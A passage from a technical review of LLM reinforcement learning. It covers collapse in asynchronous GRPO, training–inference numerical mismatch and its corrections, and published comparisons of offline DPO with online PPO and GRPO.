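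Training can fail at long lags. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO without correction got steadily worse as the lag grew, and collapsed at a lag of 32 steps. The paper's method, which controls gradient alignment, remained stable at that lag. At a lag of 16 steps, it scored 53.7% with Qwen3-8B, almost the same as training on fresh answers (53.8%).

How far the model has moved depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They found that the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between weight transfers. If the highest stable rate were 10⁻⁶ with a transfer every 8 updates, it would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ with a transfer every 32.

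Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and a run whose reward rises for longer isn't necessarily stable. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in offline training, where runs collapsed when the learning rate summed over updates reached about the same value. Song and colleagues recommend a coarse sweep over both settings, followed by a test as long as the intended run.

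### The mismatch ratio and the update ratio

Even without stale answers, two programs can disagree about the same model. For one token of an answer, let q be the probability that the generation software used when it sampled the token, p the probability that the training software computes from the same weights, and p′ the probability that the training software computes after some updates. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, define two ratios:

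mismatch ratio k = p / q

update ratio ρ = p′ / p

Suppose q is 0.500, p is 0.490 and p′ is 0.539. Then k = p/q = 0.98 and ρ = p′/p = 1.10. Their product, p′/q = 1.078, compares the current model with the distribution that produced the token. PPO's clipping is meant to control ρ, which changes because of training. If both programs agreed exactly, k would always be 1.

These effects are hard to separate in practice. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the ratio in an asynchronous system's loss can reflect both policy lag and differences in GPU kernels, number formats and expert routing. It also points out that a fixed clipping range becomes more brittle as staleness grows.

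Small errors per token compound over a whole answer, just as small updates do. The table shows two simplified cases. In the first, the errors in log-probability are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the second, they all have the same sign and a size of 0.001.

| Error in each token's log-probability | Factor for a 500-token answer | Factor for a 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
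| Random, standard deviation 0.01 | 1.25 (typical) | 2.7 (typical) |
| Always 0.001 in the same direction | 1.6 | 22,000 |

Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the answer's length. Consistent errors are ten times smaller per token here, but they do far more harm in a long answer.

The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies a token's gradient by k, so that tokens the generation software samples too often count for less. But occasional large values of k can dominate a batch, so developers limit their effect. When k exceeds a cap C, truncation sets the weight to C, while masking sets it to zero. With C = 2, a token with k = 5 gets a weight of 2 under truncation and 0 under masking.

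Either operation can use a separate ratio for each token or one ratio for the whole answer. Token weights vary less, but they don't correct for the preceding text also coming from a slightly different distribution. Whole-answer weights do, but they vary much more, as the table suggests.

### Where the differences come from

Generation software produces one token at a time, while training software processes a whole answer in parallel, and the two often use different kernels. They therefore often add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding.

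Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse, because rounding can also change which experts are chosen. Yu and colleagues measured this in September 2026 by loading identical weights into vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. They compared a small mixture-of-experts model with a dense model, which has no experts to choose between, at 6,000 positions in generated text.

| | Dense, Qwen1.5-14B | Mixture of experts, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B |
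|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities that differ by more than 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

These figures cover the most likely next tokens at each position, not only the sampled token. In the mixture-of-experts model, the two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and chose the same experts in every layer at only 8% of positions. Differences above 0.5 were about four times as common at positions where the choice of experts differed in at least seven layers as at positions where it differed in none.

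Even when routing matched in all 24 layers, such differences were far more common than in the dense model, so routing at a given position can't fully explain them. Earlier tokens may have gone through different experts and left lasting effects on the hidden state. Yu and colleagues did not force the programs to use the same experts in this measurement, so they describe routing as a major amplifier of the mismatch and not its only source.

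### Training without a mismatch

Researchers need a run without the mismatch to measure how much it contributes to collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generation program whose log-probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. It uses the same model code and kernels as the training software, and keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size.

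The cleanest comparison used REINFORCE, which updates the model once on each batch, so no answers were stale. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward rose to 0.753 and the validation reward to 0.534. Only the generation software differed, so this is strong evidence that a mismatch alone can make a training run fail.

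The next experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with several updates per batch. In this setup, the developer must choose the denominator of the ratio in the loss. Recomputation uses p, which the training software computes, while bypass uses q, which the generation software recorded.

| Set-up | Ratio in the loss | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | p′/p, which equals p′/q | Stayed around 0.93 |
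| vLLM with recomputation | p′/p | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero after about step 1,665 |
| vLLM with bypass | p′/q | Fell to about 0.4 without collapsing to zero |

VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds and in a test on a Llama 3.2 model.

Recomputation leaves k out of the loss, which skewed the updates differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages. Bypass uses the right denominator, but its gradient still comes from the training software. During the first ten steps of a test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities in the bypass run moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantages. The paper reports no such cases with VeXact, which is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one also affects others.

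Monitoring can miss this failure. With recomputation, the usual estimates of KL divergence between the current and previous policies stayed close to VeXact's for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. These estimates use p′/p, which excludes the generation software, so a developer should also log the difference between p and q. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* reports that this difference grew before collapse in every method that collapsed.

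### Why online training amplifies small errors

Supervised fine-tuning works well on answers from entirely different models, so it seems odd that online training should fail over rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin trace the difference to a feedback loop. For one position in an answer, they split the expected update into two parts:

expected update = E[R] · E[s] + Cov(R, s)

R is the reward or advantage, and s is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability in the training software. The averages are over tokens sampled by the generation software. The covariance is the useful term because it depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. The other term is zero when the two programs compute the same probabilities, because E[s] is then zero. When the probabilities differ, that term moves the trained model towards the generation software's version of it, which Marek and Ryabinin call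 drift.

Suppose the generation software's rounding always adds one percentage point to the probability of a word, and every answer gets a reward of 1. The training software initially gives the word a probability of 50%, so it appears in 51% of samples, and training moves the model towards 51%. After the next weight transfer, the word appears in 52% of samples. The target rises again after every transfer, although the rewards are identical and so contain no information. With a fixed set of samples, the model would stop at 51%.

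Marek and Ryabinin tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on number puzzles by slightly changing the weights of the model copy that generated answers. Online training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, which have the largest average, and most stable when they subtracted each group's mean reward. Subtracting the mean reduces drift but does not remove it, because some partial answers are still more promising than others.

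The proposed remedy, score centring, subtracts E[s] from each token's gradient. Storing the generation software's 128 largest log-probabilities at each position is enough to estimate this average closely. Score centring matched or beat importance weighting in models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters when the generation copy used reduced precision, and its advantage grew with the mismatch. With mild reductions in precision, however, the 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 800 steps without any correction, so a measurable mismatch doesn't always cause visible damage, at least in a short run.

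### Lowering the learning rate when answers lengthen

In *Beyond Precision* (February 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues argued that the mismatch is an optimisation problem and not just a fixed amount of numerical noise. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, around step 300 the mismatch rose sharply and validation accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm also grew, which they interpreted as increasing noise. With the same software and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed much lower.

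They lower the learning rate only later in training, using answer length as a warning sign, because a low rate throughout would slow early learning. The average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000–4,000 at around step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold, though the actual error may be much smaller.

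The schedule works as follows:

1. Train at the initial rate and record the step at which answers suddenly lengthen.
2. Multiply that step by about 1.8 to get the decay period.
3. Halve the learning rate at the end of each period until it reaches 10% of its initial value.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, periods of 125 and 204 steps stabilised training, while 250 only delayed the collapse. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 160 worked best, and the AIME 2024 score declined at 204. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two searches on closely related models, so it is a starting point for other projects.

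The VeXact results are consistent with this argument. In a feedback loop, the damage depends on both the error at each weight transfer and how far the model moves in response. VeXact removes the error, and a lower learning rate reduces the movement. VeXact provides better evidence of the cause, because changing the learning rate also affects everything else in a run.

It is unclear how long the benefit of a lower rate lasts. If the timing rule from Song and colleagues applied here, a run that collapses at step 300 with a rate of 10⁻⁶ would collapse at about step 3,000 with a rate of 10⁻⁷. Their rule comes from runs with stale answers, so this estimate is rough, but it is a good reason to test a reduced rate for the full length of the planned run.

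### Float16 against bfloat16

Float16 values are spaced eight times more finely than bfloat16 values. In a test on Qwen3-4B, Zhang, Ning and colleagues found that switching to float16 cut the average difference in log-probability between the two programs from 0.0122 to 0.0016, a factor of 7.6, close to what the spacing would suggest. The float16 run learned faster at first, but both runs ended with similar rewards and neither collapsed.

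*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* reports much larger effects. Its main test used 1,460 maths questions, each of which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already answered correctly in 20–80% of attempts, so training with a sound method should eventually enable the model to answer nearly all of them correctly. The researchers ran each GRPO variant in two training libraries, veRL and Oat.

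| Method in bfloat16 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | Collapsed after peaking at 73% (veRL) and 84% (Oat) |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | Collapsed after peaking at 82% and 88% |
| GSPO, which clips whole-answer ratios | Lasted longer, but its gradient norm became invalid after 1,200 steps in veRL |
| GRPO with masked whole-answer weights | Stable but slow, reaching at most 95% |

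With float16 for both generation and training, a simple policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%, and it scored 39% on AIME 2024, against 34% for the stable bfloat16 method. The differences between methods also almost disappeared in float16. Training in bfloat16 but generating in float32 was stable too, though generation took nearly three times as long.

Other results are less favourable for float16. When Zhang, Li and colleagues switched to it, their run collapsed much as it had in bfloat16, and their learning-rate schedule then stabilised it. Yu and colleagues found gains of only 0.0 to 0.3 points from float16 on three mixture-of-experts models. Finer rounding makes the programs less likely to choose different experts, but doesn't guarantee that they agree. Float16 is a sensible early experiment because it takes little effort to try, but runs still need monitoring.

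### Corrections have thresholds of their own

The stability results for importance weights also conflict. Truncated token weights failed in the float16 study's bfloat16 runs but were the only correction that prevented collapse in experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncated token weights with a rule that rejected answers with a large total mismatch came closest to the run without a mismatch. Rejecting by p/q worked better than rejecting by p′/q, which also penalises the model for learning. *P1-VL* (2026), the report on a model for physics olympiads, describes using masked whole-answer weights.

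Yu and colleagues compared many of these corrections with three seeds each. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after training on GSM8K.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated token weights, C = 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
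| Masked token weights (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Masked whole-answer weights | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| Calibrated weights (CIS) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS, their own method, is based on the observation that the same disagreement changes k much more for unlikely tokens. If the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of two, k is 1.9 when p is 0.1 but only 1.01 when p is 0.99. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on unlikely tokens. CIS instead sets the cap at 1 + λ(1 − p), with a small lower limit on 1 − p to avoid reacting to rounding. At the recommended λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.23 for one with p = 0.9.

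CIS has the highest average on every model, but it leads IcePop by less than a point each time, and the standard deviations between seeds are 0.3 to 0.7 points. No uncorrected run scored below its starting model on average, so these results concern accuracy more than collapse.

Poorly chosen thresholds did far more damage than omitting the correction. On the smallest model, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 cut the average from 31.4% to 8.9%. Adding a lower limit to the weights in CIS cut it from 34.8% to 6.0%. Importance weighting thus adds another sensitive hyperparameter to online training, and a tighter cap isn't necessarily safer.

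### What the remedies cost

Replaying expert routing addresses the mismatch more directly in mixture-of-experts models. The generation software records which experts processed each token, and the training software uses the same ones. Zhang, Ning and colleagues found that this reduced the difference in log-probabilities between the two programs by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the reward curves were similar with and without replay.

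Using the same number format for generation and training also helps when developers want to generate answers faster. Qiu and colleagues generated answers in an 8-bit format (FP8) and trained in bfloat16, with token weights truncated at 2. A dense 8-billion-parameter model learned about as well this way as with bfloat16 throughout. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts run crashed at around step 700 despite the truncation, but using FP8 for training too avoided the crash. FP8 training still collapsed after about 500 steps when the gradients used an FP8 variant with a narrower range.

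The table brings together the costs of the main remedies.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Truncated or masked importance weights | An extra forward pass in common GRPO software, about a quarter of training compute, plus a threshold to tune |
| Score centring | Storing up to 128 log-probabilities per generated token |
| Replayed expert routing | Steps 1.9% longer in Relax and 32% longer in veRL |
| Matched kernels with a fixed order of additions | Slower generation and a lot of engineering |
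| Float16 for generation and training | No loss of speed, but a risk of overflow in some models |
| Float32 for generation only | Generation nearly three times slower |
| A staleness limit of zero instead of one version | Steps 56% longer in Relax's test on Qwen3-4B |
| A lower learning rate | Slower learning, and possibly only a later collapse |

Matched kernels address rounding differences but not stale answers, and a strict staleness limit does the opposite. Importance weights and score centring do not remove the differences between the training and generation software, so the final model may still perform slightly worse in the generation software, which serves users, than in the training software.

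A developer can reasonably start by measuring the difference between p and q, then match the number formats and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the routing. If the difference still grows, the developer can add a correction and lower the learning rate. No published study has tested this sequence as a whole.

### What carries over to learned reward models

Most of this evidence comes from maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. Online RLHF for a general assistant usually relies on a learned reward model instead. The mismatch arises before anything scores the answers, so its numerical causes, the effect of routing and the benefit of matched kernels should carry over to RLHF. The feedback loop should also carry over, because drift requires only a non-zero average reward or advantage at some point in an answer.

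The numbers are less likely to carry over. Song and colleagues used rewards of 0 or 1, and Zhang, Li and colleagues assumed the same in their proof about answer length. A learned reward has a different scale and more noise, which could change both the stable learning rate and the time to collapse. Chat answers are often much shorter than worked solutions to maths problems, so errors have fewer steps over which to compound. When chat answers get longer, the reason may be that the reward model gives long answers higher scores, which makes length a less reliable warning of instability.

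Training reward is also a weaker warning sign when it comes from a learned reward model. With checkable answers, a falling reward means that the model is solving fewer problems, but a learned reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse, as Gao and colleagues showed. A developer using one needs to monitor the mismatch between the two programs and judge sampled answers separately, because eliminating the mismatch would not fix a flawed reward model.

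### Why offline runs avoid the mismatch

A purely offline run doesn't generate responses, so the training software's probabilities don't have to match those of a separate generation program. The training software can compute every log-probability in the DPO loss, which doesn't include the probability with which another model originally sampled the response. Rounding can still distort the margin, as the previous section explained, but the error never feeds back into the data because updates can't change the stored responses.

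In Marek and Ryabinin's experiment, offline runs were stable only when no answer had a negative reward, the opposite of their result for online runs. They cite Ren and Sutherland's explanation that the log-probability of answers with negative rewards can fall without limit, as can happen to rejected responses in DPO.

A developer who trains with DPO in rounds and collects new answers between them has to run generation again, but the DPO loss still doesn't use the probabilities with which those answers were sampled. The data also changes only once per round, so a feedback loop has far fewer chances to build up than in a run that refreshes its answers every few updates.

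## Comparing offline training with online RLHF

Offline runs avoid the feedback loop between generation and training, but they may still produce worse models than online ones. To find out, researchers need to train both kinds of model and compare them, and the result depends heavily on which factors they keep the same.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

| Condition | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
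| Starting model | DPO does worse when the starting model differs from the one that wrote the pairs |
| Preference data | A reward model with extra labels, or a program that checks answers, gives the online side information that DPO lacks |
| Tuning budget | The method with more searching behind it looks better |
| Compute | An online run can cost many times as much as an offline run |
| Training seeds | One lucky or collapsed run can decide the result |
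| Evaluation | A judge or benchmark may favour one method's style |

Researchers cannot give DPO and PPO both the same number of runs and the same compute. In *Tulu 3*, the PPO run took about 14 times as many node-hours as the DPO run. At that ratio, nine runs of each method would give PPO about 14 times the compute, and equal compute would allow about 14 DPO runs for each PPO run.

The invented scores below show how much this matters. Each method has five settings, and each score is averaged over many seeds, so the differences between scores are not due to chance.

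| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 35 | 41 | 48 | 55 | 62 |
| Online | 30 | 56 | 57 | 58 | 59 |

The offline method's best run scores 62, compared with 59 for the online method's best, but the online method has the higher median, 57 compared with 48. A developer who picks one setting for each method at random gets a better model from the online method 64% of the time. If an online run takes as much compute as five offline runs, the offline method does better for the same compute, because the developer can try all five offline settings and keep the model that scores 62. This assumes the developer can tell which model is best, and validation loss is a poor guide to that.

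### The comparisons of 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compares DPO with PPO on dialogue and programming. It also tests iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers between rounds and a reward model or program tests label them.

| Task and model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
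| SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved within five attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, Code Llama 34B | Solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO beat ordinary DPO wherever the study tested both. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. But PPO did not always improve on the SFT model. With Code Llama 7B, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, while the SFT model solved 30.0%.

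DPO's safety results depended heavily on its data. DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time when it started from an SFT model trained on general instructions. Further SFT on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra SFT. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its answers scored much lower for helpfulness.

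PPO beat iterative DPO in this comparison only after a lot of tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the study's improvements, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, well below SFT and iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. The main text describes changes to DPO's starting model and data, but no sweep over β or the learning rate.

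DPO's score of zero on CodeContest looks like a collapse, since the model wrote many meaningless code fragments after one pass over the data. The result shows that DPO can fail badly on hard programming problems, though a lower learning rate or a likelihood term might have prevented it.

Xu and colleagues also prove that any policy PPO can reach from a reward model fitted to the preference data minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies minimise it too, because the loss does not directly limit the probability of answers outside the dataset. Suppose the dataset has one pair, in which answer A is preferred to answer B, and the reference model gives A and B 50% each and answer C 0%. A model that gives A 10%, B 0% and C 90% then has a DPO loss of zero, but PPO's KL penalty rules it out. The example is extreme, because real language models give every answer some probability.

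In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods using the same labelled data. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B and used each of five datasets both to train the model with DPO and to train a reward model for PPO. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
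| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed the offline method in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. A paired test of the gap's consistency across datasets gives p < 0.05, but it does not measure how much either method's results vary between seeds. PPO's average gains were 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, while truthfulness fell by 2.5.

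The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. They also varied PPO's KL coefficient and described it as important for performance, but they report no similar sweep for DPO in the main text. PPO's small lead could therefore partly reflect tuning.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that online methods clearly outperform offline ones and investigates why. According to Ivison and colleagues, the study applied the IPO loss to both static data and data refreshed in various ways, so the choice of loss cannot explain the gap. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained it by itself. Offline training produced models that were better at ranking pairs but worse at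 writing answers, which fits the earlier finding that ranking accuracy can rise while answers get worse. The abstract does not give the size of the gap or the amount of tuning on each side.

Which method performs best can depend on what the evaluation measures. In a later study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers on unfamiliar data, DPO and PPO were the safest, and PPO best combined short answers with useful alternatives when it refused a request. In the appendix, the researchers report tuning only PPO's KL penalty and describe no hyperparameter search for DPO.

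### Refreshing the answers during DPO

PPO and DPO differ in both their losses and their data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two by keeping the DPO loss fixed while varying how often they refreshed the model that generates the answers. They also trained with GRPO, refreshing that model after every update.

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer. For chat, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The offline runs used answers from the starting model and the same scorers as the online runs, so they were not disadvantaged by another model's data or by weaker labels.

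| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
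| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first three benchmarks test maths and the last two test chat. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

Refreshing the answers every 100 updates was enough for the full benefit in maths. In chat, refreshing them every 5 or 10 updates also worked much better than offline training. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly in maths, and each did better on one of the two chat benchmarks. Fresh answers therefore mattered more in these experiments than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses.

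The runs shared a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and every DPO run on the same task used the same β (0.1 for maths and 0.01 for chat). A β that suits fresh answers may not suit old ones, so sharing settings doesn't mean each method was tuned equally well. In the maths experiments, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference model during training, while the offline run kept it fixed, which may have held the offline-trained model closer to its starting point. This difference can't explain the chat results, because every chat run kept the reference model fixed.

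The chat runs made up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts, or about 48 passes. The offline run learned from the starting model's answers throughout. The researchers limited any late decline by choosing the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward on separate prompts. The standard errors for the maths scores come from 50 sampled answers to each problem, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

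### Stability problems in the refreshed runs

Lanchantin and colleagues saw several kinds of instability:

- **Sudden divergence.** DPO training often diverged without warning. Raising Adam's numerical stability constant reduced this, and the maths runs used 10⁻⁴ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸.
- **Long refresh intervals.** An interval of 100 updates worked in maths but was too unstable with the chat settings.
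- **Shrinking answers.** In maths, online DPO with a fixed reference model could collapse into very short answers, and the validation reward fell too. Short answers were more likely to be correct early in training, which may have started the trend.
- **Growing answers.** In chat, answers became longer because the reward model favoured length.
- **Falling variety.** In maths, the model's next-token choices became much less varied in every online and semi-online run. Offline training may have had the same effect, but the measurement used answers from the starting model and so could not detect it.

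Raising the constant in Adam's denominator also changes how other settings affect training. With the gradient norm capped at 1.0, a typical gradient entry in an 8-billion-parameter model is at most about 10⁻⁵. A constant of 10⁻⁴ then dominates the denominator, so steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal size and Adam behaves much more like SGD. β therefore affects the step size again, and a learning rate from one of these maths runs may be too high for a run with the usual constant.

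Adding a likelihood term did not help, probably because the chosen responses were not becoming much less likely. Using every pair of correct and incorrect answers instead of one random pair also made little difference.

Online training can also damage skills that its reward doesn't cover. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together gave a score of 57.3%, and chat scores were slightly higher than with chat training alone.

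### How sensitive online methods are

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) varied several settings while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table lists these results alongside evidence from the other studies.

| Setting | Method | What happened | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
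| KL coefficient | GRPO | 0.0075 and 0.01 worked best, and 0.04 was much worse | Lian |
| Group size | GRPO | Four answers beat two, and eight were only slightly better than four | Lian |
| Group size | GRPO | Four, eight and twelve answers gave 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% on MATH-500 | Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Entropy bonus | PPO | Accuracy fell | Lian |
| Learning rate | PPO | A higher rate learned faster but fluctuated more | Lian |
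| Batch size | PPO | A batch larger than 64 raised the introductory APPS score from 38.1% to 42.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| Training prompts | PPO | Adding maths and coding prompts cut a Llama 3 8B model's average from 65.8 to 58.9 | Ivison and colleagues |

A KL coefficient of 0.04 did badly in Lian's runs, although *DeepSeekMath* used that value for a 7-billion-parameter model. Copying a published setting is therefore as risky in online training as in DPO. Very small coefficients didn't improve accuracy either, and they made GRPO's answers shorter, sometimes with no reasoning.

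The best coefficient also depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO was less sensitive to it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model than with a 13-billion-parameter one, and that the larger model allowed a lower coefficient. Janiak and colleagues chose their coefficient to keep the KL divergence below 6, because wrongful refusals rose steeply above that value.

Larger groups help because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. With right-or-wrong rewards and a chance p of a correct answer, the probability of such a group is

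pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where G is the group size. At p = 0.2, this happens to 68% of groups of two, 41% of groups of four and 17% of groups of eight. Larger groups waste fewer questions, but they also take more compute to generate.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its next-token choices varied. In Lian's PPO runs, it increased the drift from the reference model and the share of clipped tokens, and accuracy stayed lower than without it throughout the 520 updates. The bonus might do better in a longer run, where a loss of variety has more time to cause harm. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a similar term in DPO at four strengths and found it hard to keep variety steady at any of them.

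There is less evidence about how much results vary between seeds. Lian reports no repeated runs, so the final GSM8K scores of 50.3% for PPO, 50.8% for GRPO and 53.3% for DAPO do not establish a ranking. The GRPO runs by Yu, Zhao and colleagues varied less between seeds (0.3 to 0.7 points) than Li's DPO runs (2.3 points), but this does not show that GRPO is more repeatable. The models differed, and the GRPO figure is for an average of five benchmarks, while the DPO figure is for a single benchmark.

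### A task where DPO failed at every β

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose analysis tools for questions about DNA. A second, frozen model then answered each question using the output of the chosen tools. Four tools were available, so only 16 selections were possible, including using no tools.

| Method | Settings tried | Accuracy |
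|---|---|---|
| No tools | – | 39.3% |
| DPO | β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with seven checkpoints in all | 39.0–39.3% |
| GRPO | Main run | 45.5% |
| GRPO | Four other combinations of group size, temperature and data | 43.9–45.6% |
| All four tools every time | – | 49.4% |

At every value of β tested, the DPO-trained model almost stopped choosing tools. GRPO's results varied by at most 1.7 points, which at first seems to be good evidence that GRPO is less sensitive.

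But the two methods learned from different rewards. The DPO pairs came from a reward that slightly favoured using fewer tools, and in 58.1% of them the chosen response used no tools. GRPO's reward did not include this preference. DPO may therefore have failed because it learned the most common chosen response, in which case tuning β might not have fixed it. Rebalancing the pairs, or training both methods on the same reward, would test this.

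The study also shows that low sensitivity to hyperparameters is informative only alongside the scores themselves. DPO's scores varied even less than GRPO's, but only because every run failed. GRPO was also consistent, yet it did worse than always using all four tools. By the end of its main run, rewards were identical within 80% of its groups, so those groups provided no training signal.

Even with matched rewards, this task could not settle the general question. Each response was a list of 5 to 13 tokens, while a chat model can give many acceptable answers, often hundreds of tokens long. Errors in log-probability can accumulate only a little over so few tokens, and the model cannot discover a new kind of answer when it has a fixed set of 16 choices. Liu and colleagues also did not vary DPO's learning rate or report results from repeated seeds.

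### Equal grids and repeated seeds

None of these head-to-head studies tested both families over equally thorough grids with several training seeds per setting. They can show that one tuned method beat another on a particular task, but not which family is less sensitive to its settings or more likely to fail when a run is repeated. Mahadik found a 295-point Elo gap between the best and worst DPO settings, but there is no equally broad PPO or GRPO search on the same data to compare it with.

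The compute required is one likely reason. Testing nine settings with three seeds each would take 27 runs per method. Based on the figures *Tulu 3* reports, those runs would use about 108 node-hours for DPO and 1,500 for PPO, before any evaluation. A study with less compute could use a small model and start with a coarse grid for each method, then repeat a good, a typical and a poor setting with new seeds. Reporting all the runs, including those that collapsed, would let readers compare the methods at equal compute as well as at equal numbers of runs.

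Other areas of reinforcement learning already use stricter designs. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, fixed the criteria for each main claim before running the experiments and used 10 to 15 seeds per claim. Those experiments mostly trained agents in simulated environments, where repeated runs take much less compute than they do for a large language model.

### The case for online training

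The main argument for online training is that it tests what the model currently writes. If an update makes a bad answer more likely, the model will soon produce that answer, and a good scorer will give it a low reward. An offline run never samples the answer, so the loss cannot correct it directly. The refresh experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues support this argument most directly, because offline DPO fell behind even though its pairs came from the starting model.

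Online training can also use prompts that have no labelled answers. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from the GSM8K training set, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model and adding no labels for those prompts to the preference data. In the best case, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%.

This advantage depends on the quality of the scorer. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse on maths when its prompts came from outside that dataset. A weak reward model can therefore misdirect training on the new answers that online methods are supposed to explore. Checking answers with a program reduces this problem, but many chat tasks can't be checked this way.

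### The case for offline training

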